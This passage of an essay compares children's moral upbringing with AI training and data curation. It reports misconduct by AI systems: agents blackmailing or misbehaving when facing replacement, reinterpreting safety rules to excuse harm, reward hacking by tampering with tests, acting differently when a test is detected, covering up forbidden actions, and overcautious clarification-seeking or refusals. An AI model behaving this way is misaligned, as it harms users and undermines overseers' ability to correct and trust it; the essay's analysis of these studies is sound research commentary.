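In a more serious experiment, the team wrote a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave, that addressed the fear of being replaced. Drawing on Buddhist thought about impermanence, they argued in it that such fear spoils judgement. They then trained two open models, each with about 32 billion parameters, on documents about this spec and then on simple conversations that followed it. In tests where an AI agent learns that its company may replace it, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on only the conversations or only the documents was much less effective. Even when the conversations included the assistant's reasoning, training on them alone left misconduct at 48% and 14%.

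Aristotle also thought that practice and teaching were both necessary, but he thought people should learn which actions are good ("the that") before they learn why ("the because"). These models got the reasons first and the practice afterwards. Reversing the two stages would directly test his view, at least for models.

The advantage may not last, though. One of the two models behaved almost as well without the documents when it was trained on enough example conversations that included reasoning. Explanations may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs, which is still a large benefit if they reduce it by a factor of 10 to 60, as Li and colleagues found.

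They also compared specs with and without reasons at equal length, which Maini's work had not done. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both longer specs made the models behave better than the short one. The clearest difference between the longer two was in how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. For the other model, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

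Adding reasons therefore helped more than extra length or detail can explain, though adding more rules also helped. It makes sense that the gap was largest for excuses, because a pupil who knows only a rule's wording can look for loopholes, which are harder to defend to someone who knows what the rule is for.

### Learning when not to

A team at Google DeepMind used similar methods to try to give Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, a set of good traits. Example conversations improved its behaviour on all four tests, which were deliberately unlike the training. In one, the model plays a therapist, and a client with delusions keeps pressing it to agree. Documents about the traits helped on most of the tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

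The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, so they wrote examples in which it did. Each example was sensible, but the trained model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Similarly, Aristotle's learner who has practised only standing firm learns to stand firm even when he shouldn't.

The Google DeepMind team had also started with a short list of traits, much like what Kohlberg called a "bag of virtues". In documents written from the list, the traits were forced into situations where they didn't belong. The version that worked best also explained how to weigh one trait against another and when to set a trait aside. Google DeepMind did not test the effect of these explanations separately, so their benefit remains an impression, though Kohlberg would have predicted it.

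### Understanding, or a wider habit?

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models. The same update mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

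The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that reasons carry over better than bare refusals, and both could still fall short. Their tests were also fictional, and the models were older. But Lindsey's warning is a reason not to read a fall from 22% to 3% as the formation of a character.

Besides good conduct, Aristotle would have required knowledge, choosing the act for its own sake, and a firm character. The models in these experiments can often state and apply the relevant principles, which is a kind of knowledge. Their firmness is partial, since the effects of the documents lasted through further training in Anthropic's experiments but faded in OpenAI's.

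Choosing the act for its own sake is the hardest condition to check. After training on advice, Claude went through five possible responses to Kyle's plan, starting with blackmail, and concluded that people ought to shut down an AI that is willing to blackmail them to survive. The argument is good, but the training data was full of good arguments, and a model that had merely learned to write them before refusing would produce the same text. Kant had the same difficulty with the honest shopkeeper. It may get worse, since Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. But Lindsey's team can look inside a model for the causes of its choice, which nobody could do with the shopkeeper.

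The cheese experiment is also a reason for doubt. The model learned whichever explanation the researchers supplied, and would presumably have learned a worse one just as readily. On Burnyeat's reading, someone who has "the because" sees why an act really is good. These models learned what somebody said was the reason and extended it to new cases. That is valuable, and it is better generalisation than drill achieved, but it can't yet fairly be called understanding.

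Most of these tests check whether a model avoids misconduct, and a model could pass many of them by always being cautious. A better test of understanding would use cases where following a rule would work against the reason for it. Suppose a model is trained to keep medical information private because revealing it can hurt people. If a paramedic asks what pills an unconscious man has taken, a model that learned only the habit would refuse to tell her, even though refusing could hurt him.

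## Where the comparison between a child and a model breaks down

Many results with models resemble results with children, or at least what philosophers expected of children. But a lesson may work on a child because the child has something a model lacks, and developers can do things to a model that parents can't do to a child.

### What a child brings to an upbringing

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Detached Lever Fallacy*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, long before today's chatbots. It attacks the idea of raising an AI like a child. The title comes from a science-fiction plot in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise and fly through asteroids. They pry off the lever that controls this and carry it to their own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it.

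Yudkowsky thinks kind but occasionally strict parents trigger responses in a child that took millions of years to evolve. Every child has the machinery for these responses, so people overlook it and credit only the parents. He compares the child to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. Cold triggers the growth only because the animal can sense cold and respond by growing more fur, which makes it more complicated than an animal whose coat is always thick. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind when people treat it kindly would be harder to build than one that is kind regardless.

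Children also do more than copy. When the adults around them speak a broken mixture of languages, children turn it into a creole, a full language with grammar that the adults' speech lacked.

Aristotle would have accepted much of this. Yudkowsky in effect asks whether an AI is more like a child or more like Aristotle's stone, which nobody can train to rise.

A model can pick up expressions of emotion from human text without anyone programming them. For example, Marks and colleagues report that Google's Gemini sometimes expresses panic when playing Pokémon, which nobody is likely to have programmed. They even worry that a model might portray its assistant as resentful if people seemed to have mistreated it. This is very close to a response that Yudkowsky thought programmers would have to write. He assumes in his essay that programmers write an AI's responses line by line, and he asks whether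 anyone would really write the code that makes an AI resent its programmers and plot rebellion when it feels deprived.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this point in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, they agree that human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model, but say that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but still have no realistic chance of producing even that act. Another page, *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, adds that a child's reactions to schooling depend on how human brains work, so a model in the same kindergarten would react differently.

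The blogger Scott Alexander gave Yudkowsky a more everyday example in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. Parents punish a child for stealing, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". A few people, such as sociopaths, learn only the second lesson. Since the same punishment can teach either lesson, the result must depend partly on the learner.

The typewriter comparison is too pessimistic about behaviour. Monkeys type at random, while training pushes a model towards particular text. Training on good examples and explanations has also improved models' conduct in situations the training did not cover. But Alexander's example shows why good conduct in a test isn't conclusive, since a model that had learned only to avoid getting caught would pass many of the same tests.

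This difference weakens Rousseau's advice in particular. His tutor could postpone lessons in virtue because he trusted the boy's nature to develop well in the meantime. A model has no such nature, so developers who remove bad text and add nothing rely entirely on the text that is left.

### A mind full of characters

A child who reads about a thief is still one person reading about someone else. According to the persona selection model, a base model is more like an author who can write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

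Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the answer in a training example. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. They compare this loosely to revising beliefs in the light of evidence. If *c* is a possible character, *x* a request and *y* the answer, the comparison amounts to

*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) × *P*(*c* | *x*).

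A character's new weight is its old weight multiplied by how likely that character was to give the answer. Suppose a careful programmer starts with 99 times the weight of a saboteur, but the saboteur is 100 times as likely to put a security flaw in code when nobody asked for one. After one such example their weights are about equal, and after a second the saboteur has about 100 times the programmer's weight. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a security class, both characters would have supplied it and their weights would hardly change. Marks and colleagues think this account is somewhat too simple for real training, but it explains why the request matters so much in inoculation prompting.

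It also explains some stranger results. One model learned to use archaic bird names and then said that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Small lies in training data could have wide effects too. If a model must keep its instructions secret, Marks and colleagues would train it to say that it can't reveal them, because training it to say that it doesn't know them would favour a character who lies. Parents run a similar risk when they falsely tell children that lying makes their noses grow.

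Developers can't easily keep a model from learning bad characters, because it has to predict text that contains them. For each token, training penalizes the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. Suppose a widow in a novel asks a swindler whether her savings are safe. A model that could continue only honest people's speech would expect a confession. If it gave the first word of his lie a probability of 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. Deleting the swindler's lines wouldn't stop the model from learning about him, because the widow's letters and the detective's questions are easier to predict with some idea of what he was doing.

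If imitation becomes second nature, as Plato thought, a model that imitates everyone should have a terrible character. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him about imitation but are hardly more optimistic about the result. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She doesn't become drunk, and if she did, she would confuse one drunk with another and predict them less well. They say the same of kindness. A company could train a model on only the kind things people have said, and the result might move people to tears, but "it wouldn't be real".

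The example of the actress is convincing about drunkenness, which would interfere with her work, but less so about vice, because a cruel actress might still predict other people well. It also covers only prediction, whereas developers later train a model to speak mostly as one character. An actress who plays a different part every night may keep her own character, but she may lose it after playing the same villain for years. Training a finished assistant on a narrow kind of bad conduct has been enough to make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Plato's claim therefore fits pretraining poorly but later training fairly well.

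The range of characters a model can write as also creates a danger that children do not face. A suitable opening can make a base model write as a swindler, whereas reading a well-brought-up girl the first page of a novel about a swindler won't turn her into one. Plato's good judge was supposed to study injustice as something foreign to his own soul, but a base model can't do this because it has no character of its own.

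Marks and colleagues don't know whether the characters explain everything an assistant does. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no aims of its own. On another, it is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. They also describe a view in between, in which training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters.

A model may switch between characters. In one example, the characters are Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know, so a teacher looking for a dishonest character would find none, but the user still gets a false impression. If models work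 this way, good exemplars are not enough, because something may go wrong in the choice between decent characters.

### Reading about courage and practising it

In pretraining, a model is like Aristotle's patients who listen to the doctor and do nothing. It predicts text about brave acts but doesn't do anything brave. Reinforcement learning is closer to practice. The model answers a question or carries out a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring conduct more likely. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual objective, which is to find the policy π, or way of acting, that maximises

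*J*(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where *r* is the reward for action *a* in situation *s* at step *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) see this kind of learning as a modern form of habituation. Aristotle said that young people lack practical wisdom because it takes experience of particular cases, and Berberich and Diepold conclude that nobody can program practical wisdom into a machine as general rules. They stress that a learner must also notice when a moral question arises. For example, on a full bus, it is easier to decide to offer an elderly woman a seat than to notice that she has got on.

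Berberich and Diepold suggest that a machine could learn its rewards from other people's reactions, from reflection on its own acts, and from moral exemplars. For exemplars they propose inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what someone does, infers what rewards would explain it, and learns to pursue the same rewards. Plutarch's biographies would be a natural source, but they contain too few cases and their situations are too unlike modern ones. Berberich and Diepold therefore want a modern "Plutarch", a collection of many people's recorded choices in test situations. They expect that participants who know they are being recorded will behave better than usual.

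That expectation is also a weakness, because a program might infer that the participants wanted to look good, just as Kant's shopkeeper might be honest only for profit.

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) turns Zagzebski's theory into formal logic. In this system, a learner admires another agent's act if the learner is pleased and believes the act has positive value. An agent whom the learner admires often enough becomes an exemplar. The learner then looks for the exemplar's traits, which are types of act that the exemplar performs in several similar situations, and adopts them. In the paper's simulation, a learner watches an admired seller truthfully describe a new item and an old one. When somebody asks the learner about a third item, it tells the truth too.

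The system is useful because it shows what the theory leaves out. Somebody has to supply the values that make an act admirable, and Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the question of where those values come from to future work. Kant's objection applies to Zagzebski's theory for the same reason. Their definition of virtue also includes any trait that enough virtuous agents share, even a morally irrelevant one such as drinking tea at breakfast.

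Reinforcement learning resembles habituation in some ways, as Berberich and Diepold argue. In both, learners change through what they do, and practice can make them worse as well as better. But *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) notes that virtue also requires deliberate choice and the right reason, and a model's high score doesn't show that it has either.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that raising a child and training a model both change the learner internally. She looks for the difference in what the training signal tracks and how the resulting dispositions carry over to new situations. She also argues that character requires three things current language models lack: something at stake for the system itself, a continuous history, and a self-model that ties this history to lasting values. A low battery, for example, limits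 a robot even if its software ignores the battery level, but a sentence about a low battery need not affect a language model. Stored conversations don't amount to a history if the model only looks things up in them. Perhaps a model could be reliably honest without any of this, which would satisfy many developers but would not meet Aristotle's standard for good character.

Others doubt that Anthropic's constitution teaches virtue at all. A commenter on *Listing the virtues from Claude's constitution*, a forum post, objects that Anthropic gives the model a list of traits and trains it to comply, whereas real virtue would emerge from practice. *Does Anthropic's Constitution really capture virtue ethics* argues that the company starts from separate principles and single acts instead of from character. But Aristotle's learners also start with what other people tell them, and a girl who divides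 a cake fairly because her father ordered her to may still become just.

### When practice rewards the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the grader scores highly. If the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, a model can score as well by tampering with the tests as by fixing the program. Developers call this reward hacking. A model that has read only stories about honest programmers could still learn it.

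Earlier reading may affect how easily this happens. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, where a model chooses among a few options, the average push towards option *i* is

*p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

where *p*ᵢ is how often the model chooses it, *r*ᵢ is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward. Suppose a model repairs a program honestly 30% of the time, cheats 3% of the time and fails otherwise. Both kinds of success score 1 and failure scores 0. The push towards honest repair is then ten times as strong as the push towards cheating. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this sort of pattern "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Good examples can therefore give honesty a head start even when the grader can't recognise it. But if a task is so hard that honest attempts always fail, training pushes the model towards cheating however rarely it cheated at first.

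Pretraining text may also affect what else a model learns from cheating. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming broadly malicious. A commenter suggests that recent pretraining text includes accounts of coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so models now associate cheating with a milder character. This is only a guess, but if it is right, it would be an unusual argument for including accounts of minor vices in training data.

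Practice can also improve a model's conduct, and it is closer than reading to what Aristotle recommended. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the subjects they had practised, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them.

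Ghasemi and Crowley discuss a way to limit the damage from a bad reward. Developers first describe how a virtuous agent would tend to act, then maximise E[*R*] − λ*L*, where *R* is the ordinary reward, *L* measures how far the learner has moved from that description, and λ sets the weight given to *L*. In a simple game, a larger λ made a program choose the honest action more often. Ghasemi and Crowley would then change the program's partners or incentives to see whether the habit lasts, much as Hartshorne and May gave the same child different chances to cheat. They also worry that every virtue may end up in a single score, which would hide conflicts such as the one between honesty and loyalty.

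With enough reinforcement learning, exemplars might matter much less. Marks and colleagues point out that programs have learned superhuman chess without any human games to copy. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* adds that heavy reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which we wouldn't expect if the training only selected a human-like character. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that a system trained only to imitate humans could cause human extinction. Even if they are right, their conclusion may not apply to an assistant trained heavily on rewards, because it no longer only imitates. Reinforcement learning grew a great deal during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less useful, but they think it could.

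### Copies, duties and second chances

Plato and Aristotle wanted to delay bad examples until a young person's character had settled. A model has no comparable age, because its developers, or anyone who downloads it, can retrain it at any time. Training on good text first may still help, but nobody can rely on it as Aristotle relied on a good childhood.

A model also starts work immediately, and much of its work requires knowledge of wrongdoing. It may have to help a bank spot fraud or tell a worried mother how adults groom children online. A six-year-old has no such work, so her parents can leave her ignorant of these things. The case for shielding a model is therefore weaker, except where it can do its work without the information, as with most details about biological weapons. Locke's advice to describe the world's tricks to a young man before he meets them suits a model better than shielding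 does.

Every copy of a model has the same faults. If one family brings up a child badly, children from other families may compensate, but millions of people may use the same model. If a model has ten million conversations a day, a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 100 times a day. Developers therefore need to care about much rarer failures than schools do. Milton's willingness to let people face temptation and sometimes fail is harder to defend for a model, because every copy can fail in the same way.

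Models also have few suitable examples to follow. Marks and colleagues mention traits that fiction rarely portrays, such as comfort with being switched off or the ability to cooperate with many copies of oneself. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that no training text describes a real superintelligent AI, so a model that became one would have to extrapolate from other characters, perhaps badly. This shortage strengthens Plato's case in the *Laws* for writing new texts. But Aristotle thought people emulate those who are like themselves, and nobody yet knows what a good superintelligent AI would be like.

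However, developers can test a model about as safely as Plato hoped to test courage with his imaginary drug. They can put a copy through a simulated temptation and then delete the copy. The simulation has to be convincing. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on documents saying it wrote code in a certain way only during tests, which then wrote code that way whenever it detected a test.

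Unlike educators, developers can also start over and compare the results. But they can rarely afford to do this with their largest models, and results from small ones may not carry over.

The table sets out the data policy that each position on human education suggests, and how well the comparison with a child supports it.

| Position on human education | Data policy it suggests | Does the comparison hold? |
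|---|---|---|
| Plato: keep bad stories from the young | Filter out harmful text | Partly. It suits precise, dangerous knowledge, but predicting ordinary text requires some grasp of bad characters. |
| Plato: write better stories | Rewrite bad text and add stories about good AIs | Fairly well, because existing text offers few suitable models for an AI. |
| Aristotle: become good by doing good acts | Reward good conduct in realistic tasks | Partly. Practice changes both learners, but a score is not the same as enjoying or choosing a good act. |
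| Aristotle: good examples first, bad ones later | Put wholesome text early in training | Weakly. Order can matter, but later training can undo what came first. |
| Plutarch: discuss bad examples with a guide | Keep harmful information and add explanations | Fairly well, though a model learns to predict both the wrongdoer and the guide. |
| Locke: describe vice before the young meet it | Include accounts of fraud and manipulation | Well, because a model needs this knowledge as soon as people use it. |
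| Milton: let people face vice and choose | Leave text unfiltered | Poorly. Predicting a bad act is not resisting a temptation, and failures spread to every copy. |
| Rousseau: postpone lessons in virtue | Filter text and add no moral teaching | Poorly, because a model has no childhood nature to guide it in the meantime. |
| Kant and Kohlberg: teach learners to judge by principles | Add reasons and hard cases | Partly. Reasons can improve conduct in new situations, but they don't show why a model acts well. |
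| Zagzebski: learn from people we admire | Raise the share of admirable characters | Partly. A model can take on a character, but developers have to decide which ones deserve admiration. |

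## Who should choose the examples?

If a developer could make a model honest and kind by choosing what it reads, people could still object that nobody should have so much control over what others learn. Critics of Plato have made the same objection, which would apply even if his guardians turned out well.

### From the city to the school library

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper called Plato's political programme totalitarian, and thought that Plato wanted to control education in order to stop all political change. Popper also blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the main question of politics. Most people answer "the wise", and then it seems foolish to limit their power. Popper preferred to ask how to set up institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. Some scholars think he was unfair to Plato, but Popper's question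 is useful either way.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state should make sure every child gets an education, but should not run most of the schools itself. General state education, he wrote, is "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", and whoever holds power chooses the mould, whether that is a king, a priesthood or the majority. Mill would allow state schools only as one experiment among many competing ones. He also wanted public examinations, but on disputed subjects such as religion and politics, examiners could ask only what people believe and on what grounds, not which belief is true.

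In ancient Greece, censorship usually covered everyone in the city, adults as well as children. Sparta barred Hippias, a travelling teacher, from giving his usual lectures but let him talk about ancient history, and Athens executed Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young. A modern school board usually removes a book only from classrooms and the school library, so a pupil can still find it in a bookshop.

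No school can teach everything, and some philosophers of education conclude that selecting material is no different from censoring it. Even a reading lesson about a visit to the doctor has to make the doctor a man or a woman, and some parents may object either way. On this view, it makes no difference whether a politician or a librarian removes a book, because the pupils lose it in both cases. Good intentions don't distinguish selection from censorship either, since nearly everyone who removes books claims to have good intentions.

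This argument shows that well-meaning professionals can censor, but not that selection and censorship are the same. A teacher with time for one play may choose *Macbeth* over *Hamlet*, but she will be delighted if a pupil reads *Hamlet* at home, whereas a censor would be annoyed. Most cases are clear, but some are not, as when a librarian throws out a book partly because it is falling apart and partly because she dislikes it.

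Developers both select and censor training data. Deleting the tenth copy of a web page is selection, but deleting instructions for making nerve gas is censorship, because developers don't want the model to learn them from any source. They have an excellent reason to censor those instructions, but if they call it quality control, outsiders will find it harder to notice when somebody uses the same filter for a bad reason.

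### A filter in the wrong hands

A filter on training data affects everyone who uses the model, including adults, so in this respect it is closer to the censorship in Plato's city than to the choice of books for a school library. Users can still read other sources, but they have to know that something is missing before they can look for it. The gap can be harder to notice than a page torn out of a book, because a model trained on no text about a massacre may still describe the year it happened fluently, without mentioning it.

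Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that people working to make models safe are also building tools for censors. They call a use misuse if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

Filtering the pretraining text takes the most money and expertise of the methods they discuss, and only someone who controls the whole training process can do it. It also has the deepest effect, because information missing from the pretraining text can't appear in a model's output unless later training or a user supplies it. Lists of banned words and websites are enough to remove text about a particular event, but removing a point of view takes a trained classifier, which better language models are making easier to build.

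Ball and Hackemann's main evidence comes from China, where companies filter out "problematic" information before training and build lists of sensitive keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models, much as Plato's official in the *Laws* was to collect approved texts. Western models also give somewhat censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available for training has already been censored.

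Two filtering experiments make this more worrying. O'Brien's team found that the gaps left by filtering are hard to fill by retraining, and Rathi and Radford found that filters work better on larger models. Both results would help a censor, but a censor would have more trouble removing attitudes, such as sympathy for protesters.

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that they exaggerate, since a government can ban foreign models and democracies have laws against manipulation. They answer that such laws work only if the state is willing and able to enforce them, and that in the United States the right to free speech might even protect a company that slants its own model.

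They don't want alignment research to stop. They want developers to disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors, and users to learn that models can censor. They also want standard tests that reveal missing information or political bias without the developer's help. These tests would be especially useful when a developer refuses to cooperate, but they can find only the gaps somebody has thought to look for.

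Finally, they want many competing models, so that no single developer controls what people can find out. Competition won't help much if the developers all use the same filter. Maini and colleagues write that their safety classifier could become a de facto standard for future training data. If it did, models from different companies could all have the same gaps.

### Report cards for data

Maini's team also proposes that anyone who releases a training dataset should publish a data safety report card with it. The card shows the share of sampled documents that received each harm score from 0 to 5, and how often phrases from 14 categories of harmful content appear per million tokens.

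This would show most outsiders more than they see now, but a card is only as good as its definition of harm. Under the scoring instructions, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs gets 2 points, or "slightly unsafe", and a sample sentence saying that we should overthrow the government because it is corrupt and doesn't care about us gets 4. A strict reader might have to give the American Declaration of Independence a 4 as well. The list of harmful phrases includes "voter suppression" and "suicide hotline", so a newspaper article exposing voter suppression raises the count as much as a plan to carry it out.

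The scores also determined which documents the team's software rewrote, and the team instructed it to write for middle-school students. A score of 2 for briefly mentioning religion could therefore cause an article for adults to be rewritten as a lesson for twelve-year-olds. The scoring standard came largely from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model whose scores the team treated as correct when testing its classifiers.

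A worse problem is that the card describes only the text that remains, so removing every mention of politics from a dataset would improve its card. A card for detecting censorship would list what the developer had removed, by topic, with a random sample of the removed documents. Maini and colleagues deserve credit for publishing their instructions and phrase lists. Without them, nobody outside the team could make these criticisms.

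### A constitution and its advisers

Anthropic publishes the values it wants its models to have. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the company's 2023 constitution for Claude was a set of short rules that drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic could therefore defend its choice of sources without defending each value.

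The current version, *Claude's Constitution*, is much longer and explains its reasons. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it, and they thank 17 outside commenters by name, including a Catholic bishop. Several Claude models also commented on drafts. The two authors admit that their aims are "not fully neutral" between ethical positions, and they hope to make value judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with.

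*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defends written principles because the public can read and debate them, unlike thousands of private ratings by hired workers. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) replies that openness alone doesn't make the principles legitimate. People in dozens of countries use Claude, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. In 2023, Anthropic tried an alternative by asking about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution. The model trained on the public's version performed at least as well as the one trained on the company's.

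Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude judge whether someone's power is legitimate by asking whether they gained it fairly, whether they use it openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account. By these standards, Anthropic's power over Claude does fairly well on openness about aims. It does worse on accountability, since users can stop paying but can't vote out the people who wrote the constitution. The constitution explains what Anthropic wants Claude to value, but it omits much that matters here, such as which web pages the company left out of pretraining.

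The company has also been meeting religious and moral thinkers. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports discussions with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and says the aim is to learn how good character forms, without tying Claude to any one tradition. After one discussion of how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, researchers gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before an important step, and misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

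So the meetings can produce useful ideas about training, but they are less convincing as a way to share the choice of values with outsiders. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal unpublished research, and Anthropic insisted that key parts of many conversations stay confidential. As a result, outsiders can't easily tell what advice Anthropic received or whether it followed any.

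Webb Keane, an anthropologist, argues in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) that companies treat religion as a rule book from which they can extract moral principles. This suits religions of scripture such as Christianity and Islam, but it distorts traditions that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. His criticism seems to apply even more to the suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views, since traditions contradict one another and hardly anyone holds the average view. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who attended one of Anthropic's meetings, was nevertheless impressed by how seriously the company's staff engaged with religion.

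Chapman (2026), in *Manufacturing Virtue*, objects to the project as a whole. She grew up in a strict Christian sect that taught her how to act like a good Christian but not necessarily how to be one, and she thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake by using faith as a tool to get good behaviour. Choosing advisers more fairly wouldn't answer her objection. But a developer has to give a model some values, and someone who shares Chapman's doubts may still care which values those are.

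### Whose freedom is at stake

People who oppose censorship in schools often argue that children will one day have to vote and decide how to live, and will do both badly if adults have hidden half the options from them. A model won't vote, and nobody knows whether it has interests of its own. Askell and Carlsmith take seriously the possibility that it does, and admit that it isn't clear what sort of consent Claude can give to its training.

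Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to endorse its values, because values that others merely impose "seem likely to be brittle". That risk is a practical reason to explain values to a model, even if the model has no interests of its own. But Claude's agreement is poor evidence that the values are good, because Anthropic trains Claude on the document it is supposed to agree with.

The interests of users are much clearer. Mill applied his principle of liberty to adults and accepted far more control over children. A developer who removes political arguments from a model's training text is treating adult users as Plato treated young guardians. This matters more as people rely on models to find things out. Ball and Hackemann cite a six-country survey in which the share of people using generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, and the most common use was looking for information.

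Users have a stronger claim to a model's knowledge than to its conduct, though. An adult may have a right to read about how swindlers work, but he has no right to an assistant that will swindle somebody for him. Developers can therefore justify shaping a model's conduct more easily than limiting its knowledge.

The standards a model applies are harder to deal with. If it gives millions of people the same verdict on euthanasia, it may mould them as Mill feared state schools would. The Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human flourishing, points out that when moral traditions conflict, the model settles the conflict before the user sees anything. Its essay also argues that Anthropic has a detailed theory of how to form Claude but no theory of how Claude forms its users. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, told the essay's author that Anthropic hadn't measured whether Claude leaves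 people better able to think without it.

Mill's rule for examinations suggests teaching a model who holds each view on a disputed question and why. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to make the best case for most political views on request, and generally not to volunteer its own. Developers who rewrite web pages as moral lessons would have to be careful with disputed questions. Few people will mind a lesson that condemns lynching, but the same software could also turn an argument about taxes into a moral lesson.

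### Planning for mistakes

No procedure will find curators wise enough for everyone to trust, so it makes more sense to follow Popper and ask how to limit the damage curators can do. Developers could start by publishing their rules for removing and rewriting text, along with random samples of what they removed. They can't publish instructions for making a virus, but an independent auditor could read the withheld documents and check whether developers had also removed, for example, a history of germ warfare.

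The reason for a removal should also affect how hard it is to reverse. Filtering the pretraining text is hard to undo, which suits dangerous technical details but is a disadvantage for disputed opinions. A developer who is unsure about those opinions could leave them in pretraining and shape how the model discusses them in post-training, which costs far less to repeat. Plato offered to let poetry back into the city if somebody could defend it, and keeping the deleted documents would make it easier for a developer to reconsider a removal in the same way.

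People outside the company also need some power to object and get an answer, which Anthropic's religious advisers don't appear to have. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves the details open.

Letting governments choose the examples would be riskier. Lawfare, a legal website, describes AI constitutions as a possible way for governments to intervene in a company's choice of values. Chinese regulators already do something like this. Ball and Hackemann report that the regulators require developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

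A citizens' council would be safer if it could demand reasons and publish its objections but couldn't order deletions. It would need members from many of the countries where people use the model. Its majority might still ignore a minority, which is why Mill wanted competing schools. Users would be better protected if they could switch to another developer's model, with different training text and a different filter, but few organisations can afford to train a large model.
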